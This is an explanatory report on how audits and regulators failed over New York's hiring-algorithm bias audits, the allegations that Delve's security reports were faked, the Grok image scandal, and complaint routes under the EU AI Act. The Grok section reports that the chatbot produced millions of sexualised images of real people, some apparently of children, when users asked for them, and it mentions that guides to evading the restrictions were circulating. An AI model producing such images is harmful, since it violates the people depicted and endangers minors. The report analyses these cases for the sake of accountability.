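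Auditors also don't have to check for bias by age, disability or pregnancy. Earlier research cited by Gerchick and colleagues links this omission to industry lobbying. In 2023 the EEOC settled its first algorithmic hiring case, over software that automatically rejected older applicants, a form of bias that an audit under Local Law 144 would not have tested for.

Employers choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment there. Most employers also rent their tools from a vendor, and usually neither they nor their auditors can directly access the vendor's training data.

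### What outsiders found

In an early trade-press report, *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black could find published audit results from only five companies. About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues organised a much larger search, in which 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

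Gerchick's team of six kept searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites until early November 2024, and spent hundreds of hours on the work. They collected 44 reports containing 116 audits. The audits covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but the law may not cover much of that software.

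The city keeps no central register of audits, so the researchers also had to save copies of the reports they found. Some employers and auditors posted each new report at the same web address as the last, which erased the old results. One report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy, so they had to leave it out of their data.

Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in the published reports they collected, and 96% were favorable, at above 0.8. But an employer with a bad result has a strong reason to keep it private, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more than the city's penalties. The published audits are therefore a selected sample, like the campaigners' footage from British farms, except that the companies themselves chose what to release.

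### Why a missing notice does not prove a breach

The students found no audit report for about 95% of the employers in their survey. Nobody outside the companies could know whether these employers were breaking the law, for reasons Wright and colleagues explain.

Some employers may not have used a hiring tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law. Some may have sent their notices by email, which the law allows, or put their reports where the students did not look. There are also less innocent explanations: some employers might never have heard of the law, or might have done an audit and hidden the results. Others may still have been looking for an auditor.

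The paper uses the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no sign that a company is complying but cannot call this a breach, because they do not know whether the rule applies. Researchers can therefore count the employers that visibly comply, but not the ones that break the law.

An employer can take its hiring tool outside Local Law 144 by giving the tool's score slightly less weight, whereas Volkswagen had no comparable way to exempt its cars from the emissions limit. The employer doesn't have to tell anyone, and the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge the decision.

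A simple change would be to require every large employer to declare publicly whether it uses a covered tool. Failing to declare would then be a breach that anyone could see, and a whistleblower could expose a false declaration. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central collection of audits, which would also make missed yearly deadlines obvious.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the system "ineffective". The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026).

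The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 line. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the DCWP. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post, the city routed three of the 12 calls correctly. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The city did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools.

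The auditors also rechecked 32 companies with published bias audits that the DCWP had already reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the quality of the bias audits, their data and methods, the independence of the people who did them, and how companies posted the results. Nobody has established that all 17 were breaches, and some companies may have had more than one, but the difference is too large for a few borderline cases to explain.

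The DCWP did not use its workbook for such checks or seek the help available from the city's technology office. As with NHTSA and the ignition switches, more complaints would not have helped much if staff could not recognise a bad audit.

The department relied on publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union to find the 32 companies it checked. This saved it a lot of work, but it limited the list to companies that had published an audit and left out any employer that used a covered tool and ignored the law completely. The auditors found their 17 potential violations among companies that had made at least some effort to comply.

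### Why hardly anyone complained

City officials treated the lack of complaints as reassuring. In June 2025, before the Comptroller's findings came out, the DCWP's commissioner told the City Council that the department had not received "a significant number" of complaints about the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). In its response to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But the number of complaints would probably have been low even if breaches were common, so it doesn't show that breaches were rare.

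Many applicants would not have known they had grounds to complain. They are supposed to learn about the software from the notice, so an employer that illegally sends none also removes the most likely prompt for a complaint. Even when applicants get a notice, a single rejection is not evidence of bias.

The misrouted calls made matters worse, but they cannot explain most of the lack of complaints. If both recorded complaints came by phone and only a quarter of such calls got through, that would suggest about eight people tried to complain. Twelve test calls are a small sample, and the true share getting through could plausibly be as low as 5%. Even that would raise the estimate only to about 40, which is very few for two years in a city with millions of workers. Some people may also have given up on the DCWP's website, where the auditors found the instructions unclear.

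The law's narrow scope discouraged complaints in another way. The DCWP invites people to report an employer that used a covered tool without an audit, a published summary or the required notices. An applicant can see that a summary is missing, but usually can't tell how much weight the employer gave the software's score. If an employer has legitimately avoided the law by reducing that weight, there is no breach to report, however biased the tool is.

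A better hotline would fix only the misrouted calls. Applicants would still need to learn that an employer had used a tool and whether the law covered it. The DCWP could have surveyed recent applicants to find out which obstacle mattered most, but it declined when the Comptroller recommended research into the low number of complaints.

### The city's response

The DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised to give complainants clearer instructions, track complaints better and get more help from the technology office. It also said it would monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate.

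However, the department declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the auditors had identified, though it said it might look at some. It blamed limited resources. Mayuga had already told the council that her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill that gap when the law passed. That is a fair complaint about how the city set up the scheme, but the lack of expertise and resources also makes it harder to justify the department's confidence that most employers comply.

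Wright and colleagues say that the law gives the DCWP no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the department could act without a complaint but rarely did. The auditors' view seems more plausible, at least for basic checks, since the department had already reviewed 32 companies it found through publications. It needs no special powers to read a company's website, although it might need them to find out how the company weighs a score.

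The department has since become more aggressive overall. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in 2026, and the mayor gave him more money and staff. His plan for regulating AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. But the DCWP's page on Local Law 144 lists no penalties against employers and no change to the rules.

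The City Council has not closed the gap either. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithms affect the city's own employees but leaves Local Law 144 unchanged. In May 2026 Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office inside the DCWP, with an online portal for complaints (intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026)), which was still in committee in June. The bill's summary refers to uses of AI that violate consumer protection laws, so it is unclear whether a rejected job applicant could use the portal to report a missing bias audit.

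Illinois has gone further by regulating outcomes as well as disclosure, so an employer there cannot comply just by publishing a bad result. Since January 2026, the state's human rights law has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and banned them from using it in a discriminatory way, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

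## The allegations that Delve's security certificates were fake

Researchers could collect 116 of New York's bias audits because those audits are public. But technology companies usually keep their security audits confidential, so a customer sees only one report from each supplier and can't compare it with others. In March 2026, customers of Delve, an American start-up that helps companies get through these audits, published an analysis of hundreds of leaked reports. They alleged that Delve had written the auditors' conclusions itself. Delve denies faking anything.

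### What the certificates cover

The two best-known security standards are SOC 2 and ISO 27001. SOC 2 comes from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. A company describes its security measures, called controls, and hires a firm of certified public accountants to test them. In a Type II report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, such as three months. Sellers and buyers treat this audit report as a certificate, though technically it isn't one. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a certification body does issue a certificate for it.

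Both are voluntary, and the company being assessed pays for the assessment, which creates the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat. Companies buy them because large customers ask for them. *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing* (Constantin, 2026) describes a compliance company that drove an LED truck around New York's Tech Week to warn AI start-ups that they were losing deals without SOC 2. That company had an obvious interest in saying so, but according to Corporate Compliance Insights, corporate buyers do insist on a report, and they tend to stop asking questions once they have it. AI companies have a particular need to reassure their customers, who give them confidential documents and medical records.

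Neither standard covers how an AI system behaves. A hospital that buys note-writing software can learn from a SOC 2 report whether the supplier restricts access to patient data, but not whether the software invents symptoms. An optional part of SOC 2, "processing integrity", concerns whether a system handles data accurately, but the auditor tests the company's procedures and does not put thousands of questions to a model. A newer standard, ISO 42001, covers how a company manages AI, but it is not a test of what the AI does.

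In March 2026 malware infected LiteLLM, a tool that developers use to connect their software to AI models. LiteLLM's maker had obtained two security certifications through Delve, according to AllMind's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about ‘fake compliance’*. The infection came at a bad time for Delve, but it doesn't show that the certifications were fake, because a company can be hacked even after an honest audit.

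### How customers came to compare their reports

In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed a few hundred Delve clients to say that a spreadsheet linking to their audit reports had been publicly accessible online and that the reports were fraudulent. Karun Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, replied that human error had exposed the spreadsheet, that the fraud claims were false and that the clients' reports were still valid.

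Some clients were not convinced, partly because passing had been so easy. They compared their experiences, analysed the leaked files and published the results on 19 March under a pseudonym. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) says that one client spent about four hours on compliance, plus two hours per employee, and later needed more than 200 hours to do the work properly. The same client says Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 and included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which experts try to break into a system. If the whole $6,000 had gone to the testers, they would have earned $30 an hour, with nothing left for either audit. The client says the test never took place.

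Delve's clients had a reason to stay quiet, since they benefited from the reports. DeepDelver admits that the client used Delve's standard policies to give a prospective customer false answers about its security, and kept quiet to save the deal. The buyers had more reason to complain, but they had not seen the leaked files. This may help explain why nearly three months passed between the email and the article.

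Delve disputes the motives of its accusers. Kaushik, in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, alleges that an attacker bought the product under false pretences and stole internal data for a smear campaign. DevelopmentCorporate, a consultant's blog, describes DeepDelver as a sales prospect rather than a client. But Kaushik also calls the leaked document "our audit tracking spreadsheet", so both sides agree that it is genuine. DeepDelver also posted the reports, so others can repeat the analysis without trusting whoever did it first.

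### What the comparison found

The leak contained 575 files: 494 SOC 2 reports, many of them drafts, and 81 forms for ISO 27001. The evidence about SOC 2 is therefore much stronger.

News coverage often described 493 of the 494 reports as nearly identical. The figure comes from a search for particular sentences. One about security software on laptops appeared in 493 reports, and another with a grammatical mistake in 492. The exception was the report for Duos Edge, part of a listed company, which had written its own description of its security. According to DeepDelver, this report still contained the same tests and conclusions as the others, even though they had little to do with that description.

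The number of companies involved was probably below 494, because the spreadsheet included test entries filled with random letters and several drafts for at least one company.

The audit results are more revealing than the shared wording. All 259 SOC 2 Type II reports recorded that the client had no security incidents, no significant changes among key staff and no departing customers during the audit period, so the auditor could not test the controls for those events. The sentence about incidents was missing the same word in every report.

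A reader of any one of these reports would have had little reason to doubt it, because plenty of small companies go three months without losing a customer. But suppose that each company had a 95% chance of doing so. If the companies were independent, the chance that all 259 managed it would be:

0.95²⁵⁹ ≈ 1 in 600,000

Even if test entries and repeat drafts reduced the number of real companies to 100, the chance that the statements were true of every client would be only about 0.6%. The calculation does not show which clients they were false for.

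Some drafts also contained the auditor's verdict before the client had supplied a description of its business or signed anything. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), DeepDelver also alleged that some conclusions existed before the observation period had ended, when an auditor could not yet know, for example, whether the company would lose any customers during the rest of the period.

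### Whether standard templates explain it

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* argues that overlap is normal. It says that most compliance platforms offer a fixed set of controls based on published standards, and that Delve used templates from auditors. Delve says that it never issued reports, and that independent auditors tested the controls and reached their own opinions.

This is a reasonable explanation for some of the evidence. Two companies that both require strong passwords can describe the rule in the same words, and an auditor can check it in the same way. A search for shared sentences would also flag honest reports built from a common template. If the 493 figure were the only evidence, Delve would have a decent defence.

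Templates are a weaker explanation for identical facts about different companies. The best innocent explanation is that the conclusions in the drafts were placeholders, which auditors replaced after testing. Delve says that it provides the draft report before the auditors test the controls, so any test results in those drafts were written before the tests.

DeepDelver compared several final reports with their drafts and says the text, including the placeholders, was identical except for the auditor's digital signature. This is damaging, but it covers only a few companies, and an auditor could have done all the tests and found that every placeholder happened to be right. The auditors' working papers should show what they tested and when, which would help greatly to resolve the question, but customers have no right to see them.

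A copied report can still be accurate, so showing that a report was false requires comparing it with the company it describes. DeepDelver does this for one client. The client's report recorded that the auditor had seen evidence of daily backups and had checked confidentiality agreements for a sample of new contractors. The client says that it made no daily backups and had no contractors. If that is true, at least one report was false in the sense used earlier for Gujarat's audits, and the comparison suggests that many others might be.

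### Comparison as a routine check

A large bank may hold SOC 2 reports from hundreds of suppliers, and it could search them for identical results without waiting for a leak. A professional body could do the same if it required auditors to deposit their reports. Neither would need to publish anything.

The AICPA adopted a small version of this idea in May 2026, when it told the accountants who review other firms' work that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) reports that they may select about five files and compare them where the risk seems high. Audits that use identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests without regard to each client's risks do not meet professional standards. This weakens the auditors' template defence, although the guidance does not name Delve or any audit firm.

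Five reports are enough to detect copying if a firm copies all of its reports. If it copies only a fifth of them, a random five would include two or more copies about 26% of the time. The check also compares reports within a single firm, so it could miss text shared between firms. DeepDelver alleges that two supposedly separate firms used the same text. One draft had the cover of an audit firm called Accorian but the licence number of another, Accorp.

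A dishonest firm could have a language model reword each report so that searches for shared sentences fail. But it would still look odd if none of the firm's 200 clients had ever lost a customer.

### How the market and the authorities responded

Delve's position changed within about two weeks. It first said its auditors were established firms, widely used in the industry. By early April Kaushik had apologised, written that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to", and announced that it was removing some audit firms and halting automation that interacted with audits. He was admitting that something was wrong with the process, but not that the reports were fake. In a separate statement, Delve offered customers free new audits and penetration tests but still denied faking evidence.

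Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, parted ways with the company in April. Insight Partners, which had led a $32 million investment, appeared to delete posts about it and later restored the main one, according to TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*. Their reasons may have gone beyond the audits, because DeepDelver had also accused Delve of passing off another company's open-source software as its own. Delve replied that the licence allowed commercial use.

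In early April, Kaushik wrote that a "significant number" of customers were already working with Delve on the new audits and tests. According to Infinity Compliance, Lovable, an AI coding company that Delve had advertised as a client, said it was not a Delve customer. The statement does not rule out that Lovable was a customer earlier.

The publicity also brought in new evidence. According to DevelopmentCorporate, DeepDelver published a second article on 28 March, based on screenshots and videos from someone who came forward after the first. Unlike a comparison of finished reports, internal messages can show who wrote the conclusions and why.

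Delve was soon named in a lawsuit as well, one of several filed after hackers stole data from Mercor, which hires gig workers to train AI models. The suit also names the maker of LiteLLM, according to a Business Insider story republished by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. The plaintiff cites the whistleblower's claims, which have not been proven in court, and she will also have to connect any fault in the certificates to the theft of her data. But the lawsuit may let her demand documents that Delve's customers could not see.

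| Response | Time after the article of 19 March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Delve publicly denies the allegations | 3 days |
| Delve apologises and removes some audit firms | About 2 weeks |
| Y Combinator and Delve part ways | Within weeks |
| A lawsuit over the Mercor breach names Delve | Less than 3 weeks |
| The AICPA tells reviewers to compare reports | About 2 months |

The AICPA's journal had published an article in February, before the allegations became public, warning that promises of "fast and easy" audits threatened the credibility of these reports. The AICPA planned to start contacting the leaders of upcoming reviews on 1 June. But a firm has a peer review only once every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), so some firms may not face the new comparison until 2029. A firm that does badly is usually ordered to improve its procedures or have an outsider check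 more of its work. The right to issue SOC 2 reports comes from state accountancy licences (SOC2Auditors), so it is up to the states to impose the stronger penalty of stopping a firm from issuing them.

Published accounts of the case describe no ruling by a court, regulator or licensing board on whether the reports were fake, and no sanction by the bodies that accredit ISO 27001 certifiers. Official investigations often begin in private, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that nobody is investigating. Oliver, an accountant, argues in the commentary *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that oversight has not kept up with the market, whether or not every allegation is true.

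Investors moved faster than the authorities because they could leave on suspicion alone. Their leaving would have been just as damaging if the allegations had been wrong. Investors also could not correct the certificates already in circulation. Delve claimed more than 1,700 customers, and its free audits were optional. A bank that had filed a supplier's report in 2025 might never hear that anyone had questioned it.

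## Grok's sexualised images and the regulators' response

Around New Year 2026, anyone on X, Elon Musk's social network, could watch the chatbot Grok turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised pictures. Musk's company xAI makes Grok, and X runs it as an account that replies in public when a user tags it. The evidence was therefore visible without a leak, which Delve's customers had needed before they could compare their audit reports. By the end of January, researchers had estimated the number of pictures, and regulators in Britain, the EU and California had opened investigations. The British and EU cases were still undecided in late 2026.

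### What X had checked beforehand

No outside body had to approve Grok before X released it. As with self-certification, X had to make the first assessment of the risks itself. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess their services' risks every year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children, and to reduce them. They must also make a separate assessment before releasing a feature that significantly changes the risks, as MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* explains.

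In its third annual assessment, dated August 2025, X (2025) rated the risk of spreading child sexual abuse material as high before its safeguards and low after them, which placed the risk in the lowest of three priority tiers. X acknowledged that AI image tools might increase the risk, but saw "no particular incident or external circumstance" that had changed it. It also said all its products went through safety checks before release. However, none of X's three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

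Only a small share of user reports concerned child exploitation, and X had treated this as a sign that such material reached relatively few people. New York's regulator was similarly reassured by the lack of complaints about hiring software. Several of X's safeguards also compared uploads with databases of known abuse images, which will not contain a picture that Grok has just made.

X has a partial defence. The assessment covered the year to June 2025, so it could not have examined the photo-editing feature, which X launched on 29 December, according to The Independent. The separate assessment before release should have caught the problem. Users got the pictures with simple requests, so a tester who tried a few obvious ones would probably have found it in minutes.

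X might also argue that Grok fell outside the assessment. Platforms have to cover their "related systems", but CREATe points out that the DSA does not define the term. Vergnolle concludes that Grok was either part of X's own service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in both cases.

### Counting the pictures

Users and journalists drew attention to the abuse by pointing to individual posts. Like the footage from British farms, those posts could not show how common the abuse was, so researchers studied samples.

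*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European research group AI Forensics, covers 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January, collected without filtering for content. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each image showed a person, how old the person looked and whether they were wearing very little. Bouchaud also checked 100 images by hand and got similar proportions.

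The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit that X had once sued over earlier research, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images, classified the sample with the help of AI, and published its results on 22 January. The New York Times (2026) analysed 525,000 images. It used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to find sexual images, and its reporters then reviewed a selection.

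| | AI Forensics | Center for Countering Digital Hate | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images posted | 25 December to 1 January | 29 December to 8 January | 1 to 7 January |
| Images analysed | 20,000 | 20,000 | 525,000 |
| Main result | 53% showed people in minimal clothing | 65% sexualised | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days |
| Children | 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing | 101 sexualised images | No estimate |
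| Estimated total on X | None | 3.0 million, including 23,000 of children | See main result |

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the Center's exact counts, from which the margin of error can be calculated. Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X, so the 101 images of children imply roughly 23,000. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a 95% range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The total of three million has a much smaller margin relative to its size, about 30,000 either way.

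Those ranges assume that the classifier was always right. The Center's classifier scored 95% on a standard measure that combines false alarms and misses, which is good enough for a category that covers most of the sample but less reassuring for a rare one. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in 200 of the other images as a sexualised child, it would produce about 100 false hits, as many images of this kind as the Center reported. The numbers are so small that a person has to check every flagged image.

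Bouchaud checked the images of people who looked 18 or younger. These made up 2% of the sample, or about 400 images, a figure that news reports often repeated. Only 30 of them showed girls or young women in minimal clothing. That is 0.15% of the sample, compared with 0.5% of the Center's sample, and the gap is too wide to be due to chance. The two groups used different definitions, and AI Forensics stopped collecting images just before the peak. It would also have missed any child whom Gemini classified as an adult.

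The Center counted people in swimwear as sexualised, so its three million will include some pictures that hardly anyone would object to. A picture also does not show whether the person in it agreed. Bouchaud's separate collection of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok gives some indirect evidence about consent, since about 95% were replies, nearly all of them under somebody else's post. Only about a quarter of the 50,000 asked for an image, so AI Forensics' later policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), is wrong to describe them all as image requests.

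Finally, any error in the total of 4.6 million would make the estimates wrong by the same proportion. That total averages about 420,000 images a day, but the forensics firm Peryton Intelligence counted only nearly 200,000 requests on the busiest day, 2 January, according to Firstpost. Peryton may have left out some kinds of request. Even if the Center's estimate were twice the true number, Grok would have made more than 10,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days.

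Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* reports that Musk accused critics of wanting an "excuse for censorship" and said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. His objections did not address the counting. Punishing users is reasonable, but it does not explain why Grok produced the pictures when they asked.

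### What stayed private

When Grok replied to an image request on X, most of the evidence was public. Anyone could see the original photo, the request, the account that made it, the resulting picture and the time. This evidence was even easier to collect than the footage from Austin's school buses, because nobody had to install a camera.

People could also use Grok through its own website and app, where they decide whether to share what they make. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations from the website and app and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity, and that the content was far more explicit than the pictures on X. The brief gives no sampling method, so the conversations show what Grok could produce but not how often people used it to make such content. A woman whose photo someone altered on X might find the result under her own post, but she might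 never learn of one made in the app.

Sampling also could not show what xAI had done to prevent the abuse. Vergnolle cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Only insiders, in a position like that of the production workers at PIP, could have supplied that information.

Even public posts are hard to study without the platform's cooperation. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research into such images by AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group. According to IT-Online, the European Commission had already fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to data.

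### Whether the fixes worked

On 9 January, X restricted image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers. Less than a week later, it announced measures to stop the account from making intimate images of people.

AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to under 10% by 13 and 14 January. A drop that large suggests that X had changed something important. But the group measured this at about the time of X's announcement, so the results cannot show how well the announced measures worked. The mix of users had also changed, with verified accounts making 22% of the images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. The lower share also does not show how many images Grok was still making.

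On 15 January, however, 29% of the images of children in the Center's sample were still online, and the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photos, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Several days later, AI Forensics was still finding pictures made with xAI's own image tool that showed people it suspected were minors, and it passed them to the French authorities (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026).

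In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes, mostly of celebrities, on Grok.com. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. Wired's finding shows that xAI was still hosting such images five months later, but not how often Grok was still making them on X. A new random sample, using January's definitions and classifier, would measure that frequency much better.

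Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, planned to test Grok on X in February and March using accounts it controlled, according to its *Transparency notice* (2023). Ofcom's October update on the case gives no results from these tests.

### How the cases stand

| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| 28 December 2025 | The Grok account posts an apology for sexualised images of two young girls |
| 2 January 2026 | French authorities open an investigation |
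| 5 January | AI Forensics publishes its count, and Ofcom contacts X |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its records on Grok until the end of 2026 |
| 9 January | X restricts image generation to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| 14–15 January | X announces further restrictions |
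| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 3 February | Britain's data protection regulator opens an investigation |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its case |

Public evidence prompted the British case. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the case followed "widespread reports" about Grok. Ofcom contacted X on the day AI Forensics published its count, and opened the case ten days before the Center published its estimate. Individual examples therefore seem to have mattered more than statistics in getting the regulator to act.

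But the pictures could not settle the case, because British law does not make a platform liable just for hosting illegal images. Ofcom has to establish whether X assessed the risks before making significant changes, took appropriate steps to protect users, and removed illegal images quickly once it knew about them (Ofcom (2026)). It has therefore sent X legally binding demands for information. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to 10% of the company's worldwide revenue. *Probe of X's Grok tests UK online safety enforcement pace* (Figueiredo and Hersey (2026)) observed at the outset that the law depends heavily on platforms' risk assessments, but there is little transparency about what happens to them.

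By October Ofcom had found that unverified accounts could sometimes open pornography that X was supposed to restrict to adults, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed it, and Ofcom stopped pursuing the child-safety part of the case to concentrate on illegal content. After nine months of work, Ofcom had not yet reached a provisional finding on Grok.

Ofcom also said in February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. British online safety law generally does not cover pictures that a chatbot makes for one person, unless they are pornographic or the service lets users share them with each other (Ofcom (2026)). AI Forensics says that the DSA does not cover Grok's website and app either. These two laws therefore barely covered the uses of Grok that outsiders could see least. Britain's data protection regulator may be able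 to go further, because it is examining whether both X and xAI used personal data lawfully in developing and running Grok.

California's attorney general is investigating xAI directly, in an investigation that also began after the images had become public. The state will have to show that the company itself broke the law, and later accounts of the case mention no outcome. Vergnolle also refers to a court complaint containing the still unproven allegation that xAI failed to adopt "industry-standard guardrails".

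The European Commission asked X about Grok in September 2025, before the scandal, according to IT-Online. When it opened its case in January, it said that the risks "seem to have materialised". The Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced those risks, and whether it submitted a separate assessment before adding Grok's features (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The second question is easier to answer, because the Commission should already know whether it received that assessment.

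On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle was still urging the Commission to reach a firm decision. That day the Commission announced its preliminary finding that Meta had inadequately assessed the risk of scam advertisements, in a case opened in April 2024 (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). If the Grok case moves at the same pace, a preliminary finding would come in the second half of 2028. National regulators cannot act in the meantime on the same points, because the Commission's case removes their power to do so, as RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* notes.

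An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the same week. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are better than enforcing the existing ones. That argument is strong for pictures posted on X, but the new ban is part of the AI Act and applies to the tools themselves, so it may cover private uses of Grok that the DSA does not.

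## Complaint routes under the EU AI Act

The ban on "nudification" tools is one of the few parts of the EU's AI Act whose breaches people can already report. Most of the Act's detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, someone who suspects that such a system is unfair may be able to write to an authority but not to report a breach of these duties.

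### Which systems their makers assess themselves

The Act lists eight areas in which AI can be high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and justice and elections. In all of them except biometrics, the maker carries out the conformity assessment alone (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). The maker checks its own quality system and technical documents against the Act's requirements and declares that the product complies.

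Makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do the same only if they have fully followed the EU's official technical standards or the Commission's substitute for them. If neither exists yet, or the maker has followed only part of a standard, it must use a "notified body", an outside certifier approved by a national authority. AI built into a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's existing procedure, which may involve an outside body.

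| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, policing and the other non-biometric areas | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems | The maker if it fully follows official standards, otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law | 2 August 2028 |

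Makers can generally choose their notified body, as PIP chose TÜV Rheinland to certify its breast implants. The exception is systems supervised by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act against the largest AI companies. The Commission will assign these systems a notified body, but the maker will still pay it directly. Gujarat's experiment changed both how auditors were chosen and how they were paid.

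The Commission can also extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law. It must consider how well self-certification has prevented harm, so a series of well-founded complaints about hiring software could help change how regulators check all such software.

### What a complaint can allege before 2027

The duties for the eight areas were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by 16 months because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities.

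The delay will last longer for some products. A system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and a type of system counts as on the market once its maker has sold the first unit. A company that launched a hiring tool on 1 December 2027 could therefore keep selling it to new employers for years without any conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

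Most AI companies update their products often, so many will probably lose this exemption quickly. But an outsider who complains about an old system may first have to show that its design has changed, and the maker has most of the evidence. The rule also gives companies a reason to describe their updates as minor.

In the meantime, a complaint can allege a breach of the Act's bans, which since February 2025 have covered practices such as scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database and inferring employees' emotions at work. A complaint can also allege a breach of the transparency rules. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to make clear that they are not human, unless this is obvious, and people who publish deepfakes have generally had to label them.

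The nudification ban took effect on 2 December 2026. If a company did not design its image generator to make sexual pictures of people without their consent, it breaks the ban only if such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and its safeguards are inadequate. A complainant may therefore need evidence of both. Repeating the request would show whether the outcome is reproducible, but doing this with pictures of children could be a crime, so that testing is best left to the authorities.

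### Who may complain to whom

The right to complain to a market surveillance authority comes from Article 85 of the Act, and a complainant doesn't have to be a victim. For most AI systems the right body is a national authority, but the AI Office has exclusive charge of two groups:

- systems whose maker also developed the general-purpose model underneath, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT
- systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, including Facebook, YouTube and LinkedIn

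The first group has exceptions, including critical infrastructure, the courts, and some systems that police forces, border authorities or banks provide.

The AI Office takes complaints through an online form. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* requires complainants to give their name, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains that consumers and public interest groups can use the form even if they have no professional connection to the company concerned.

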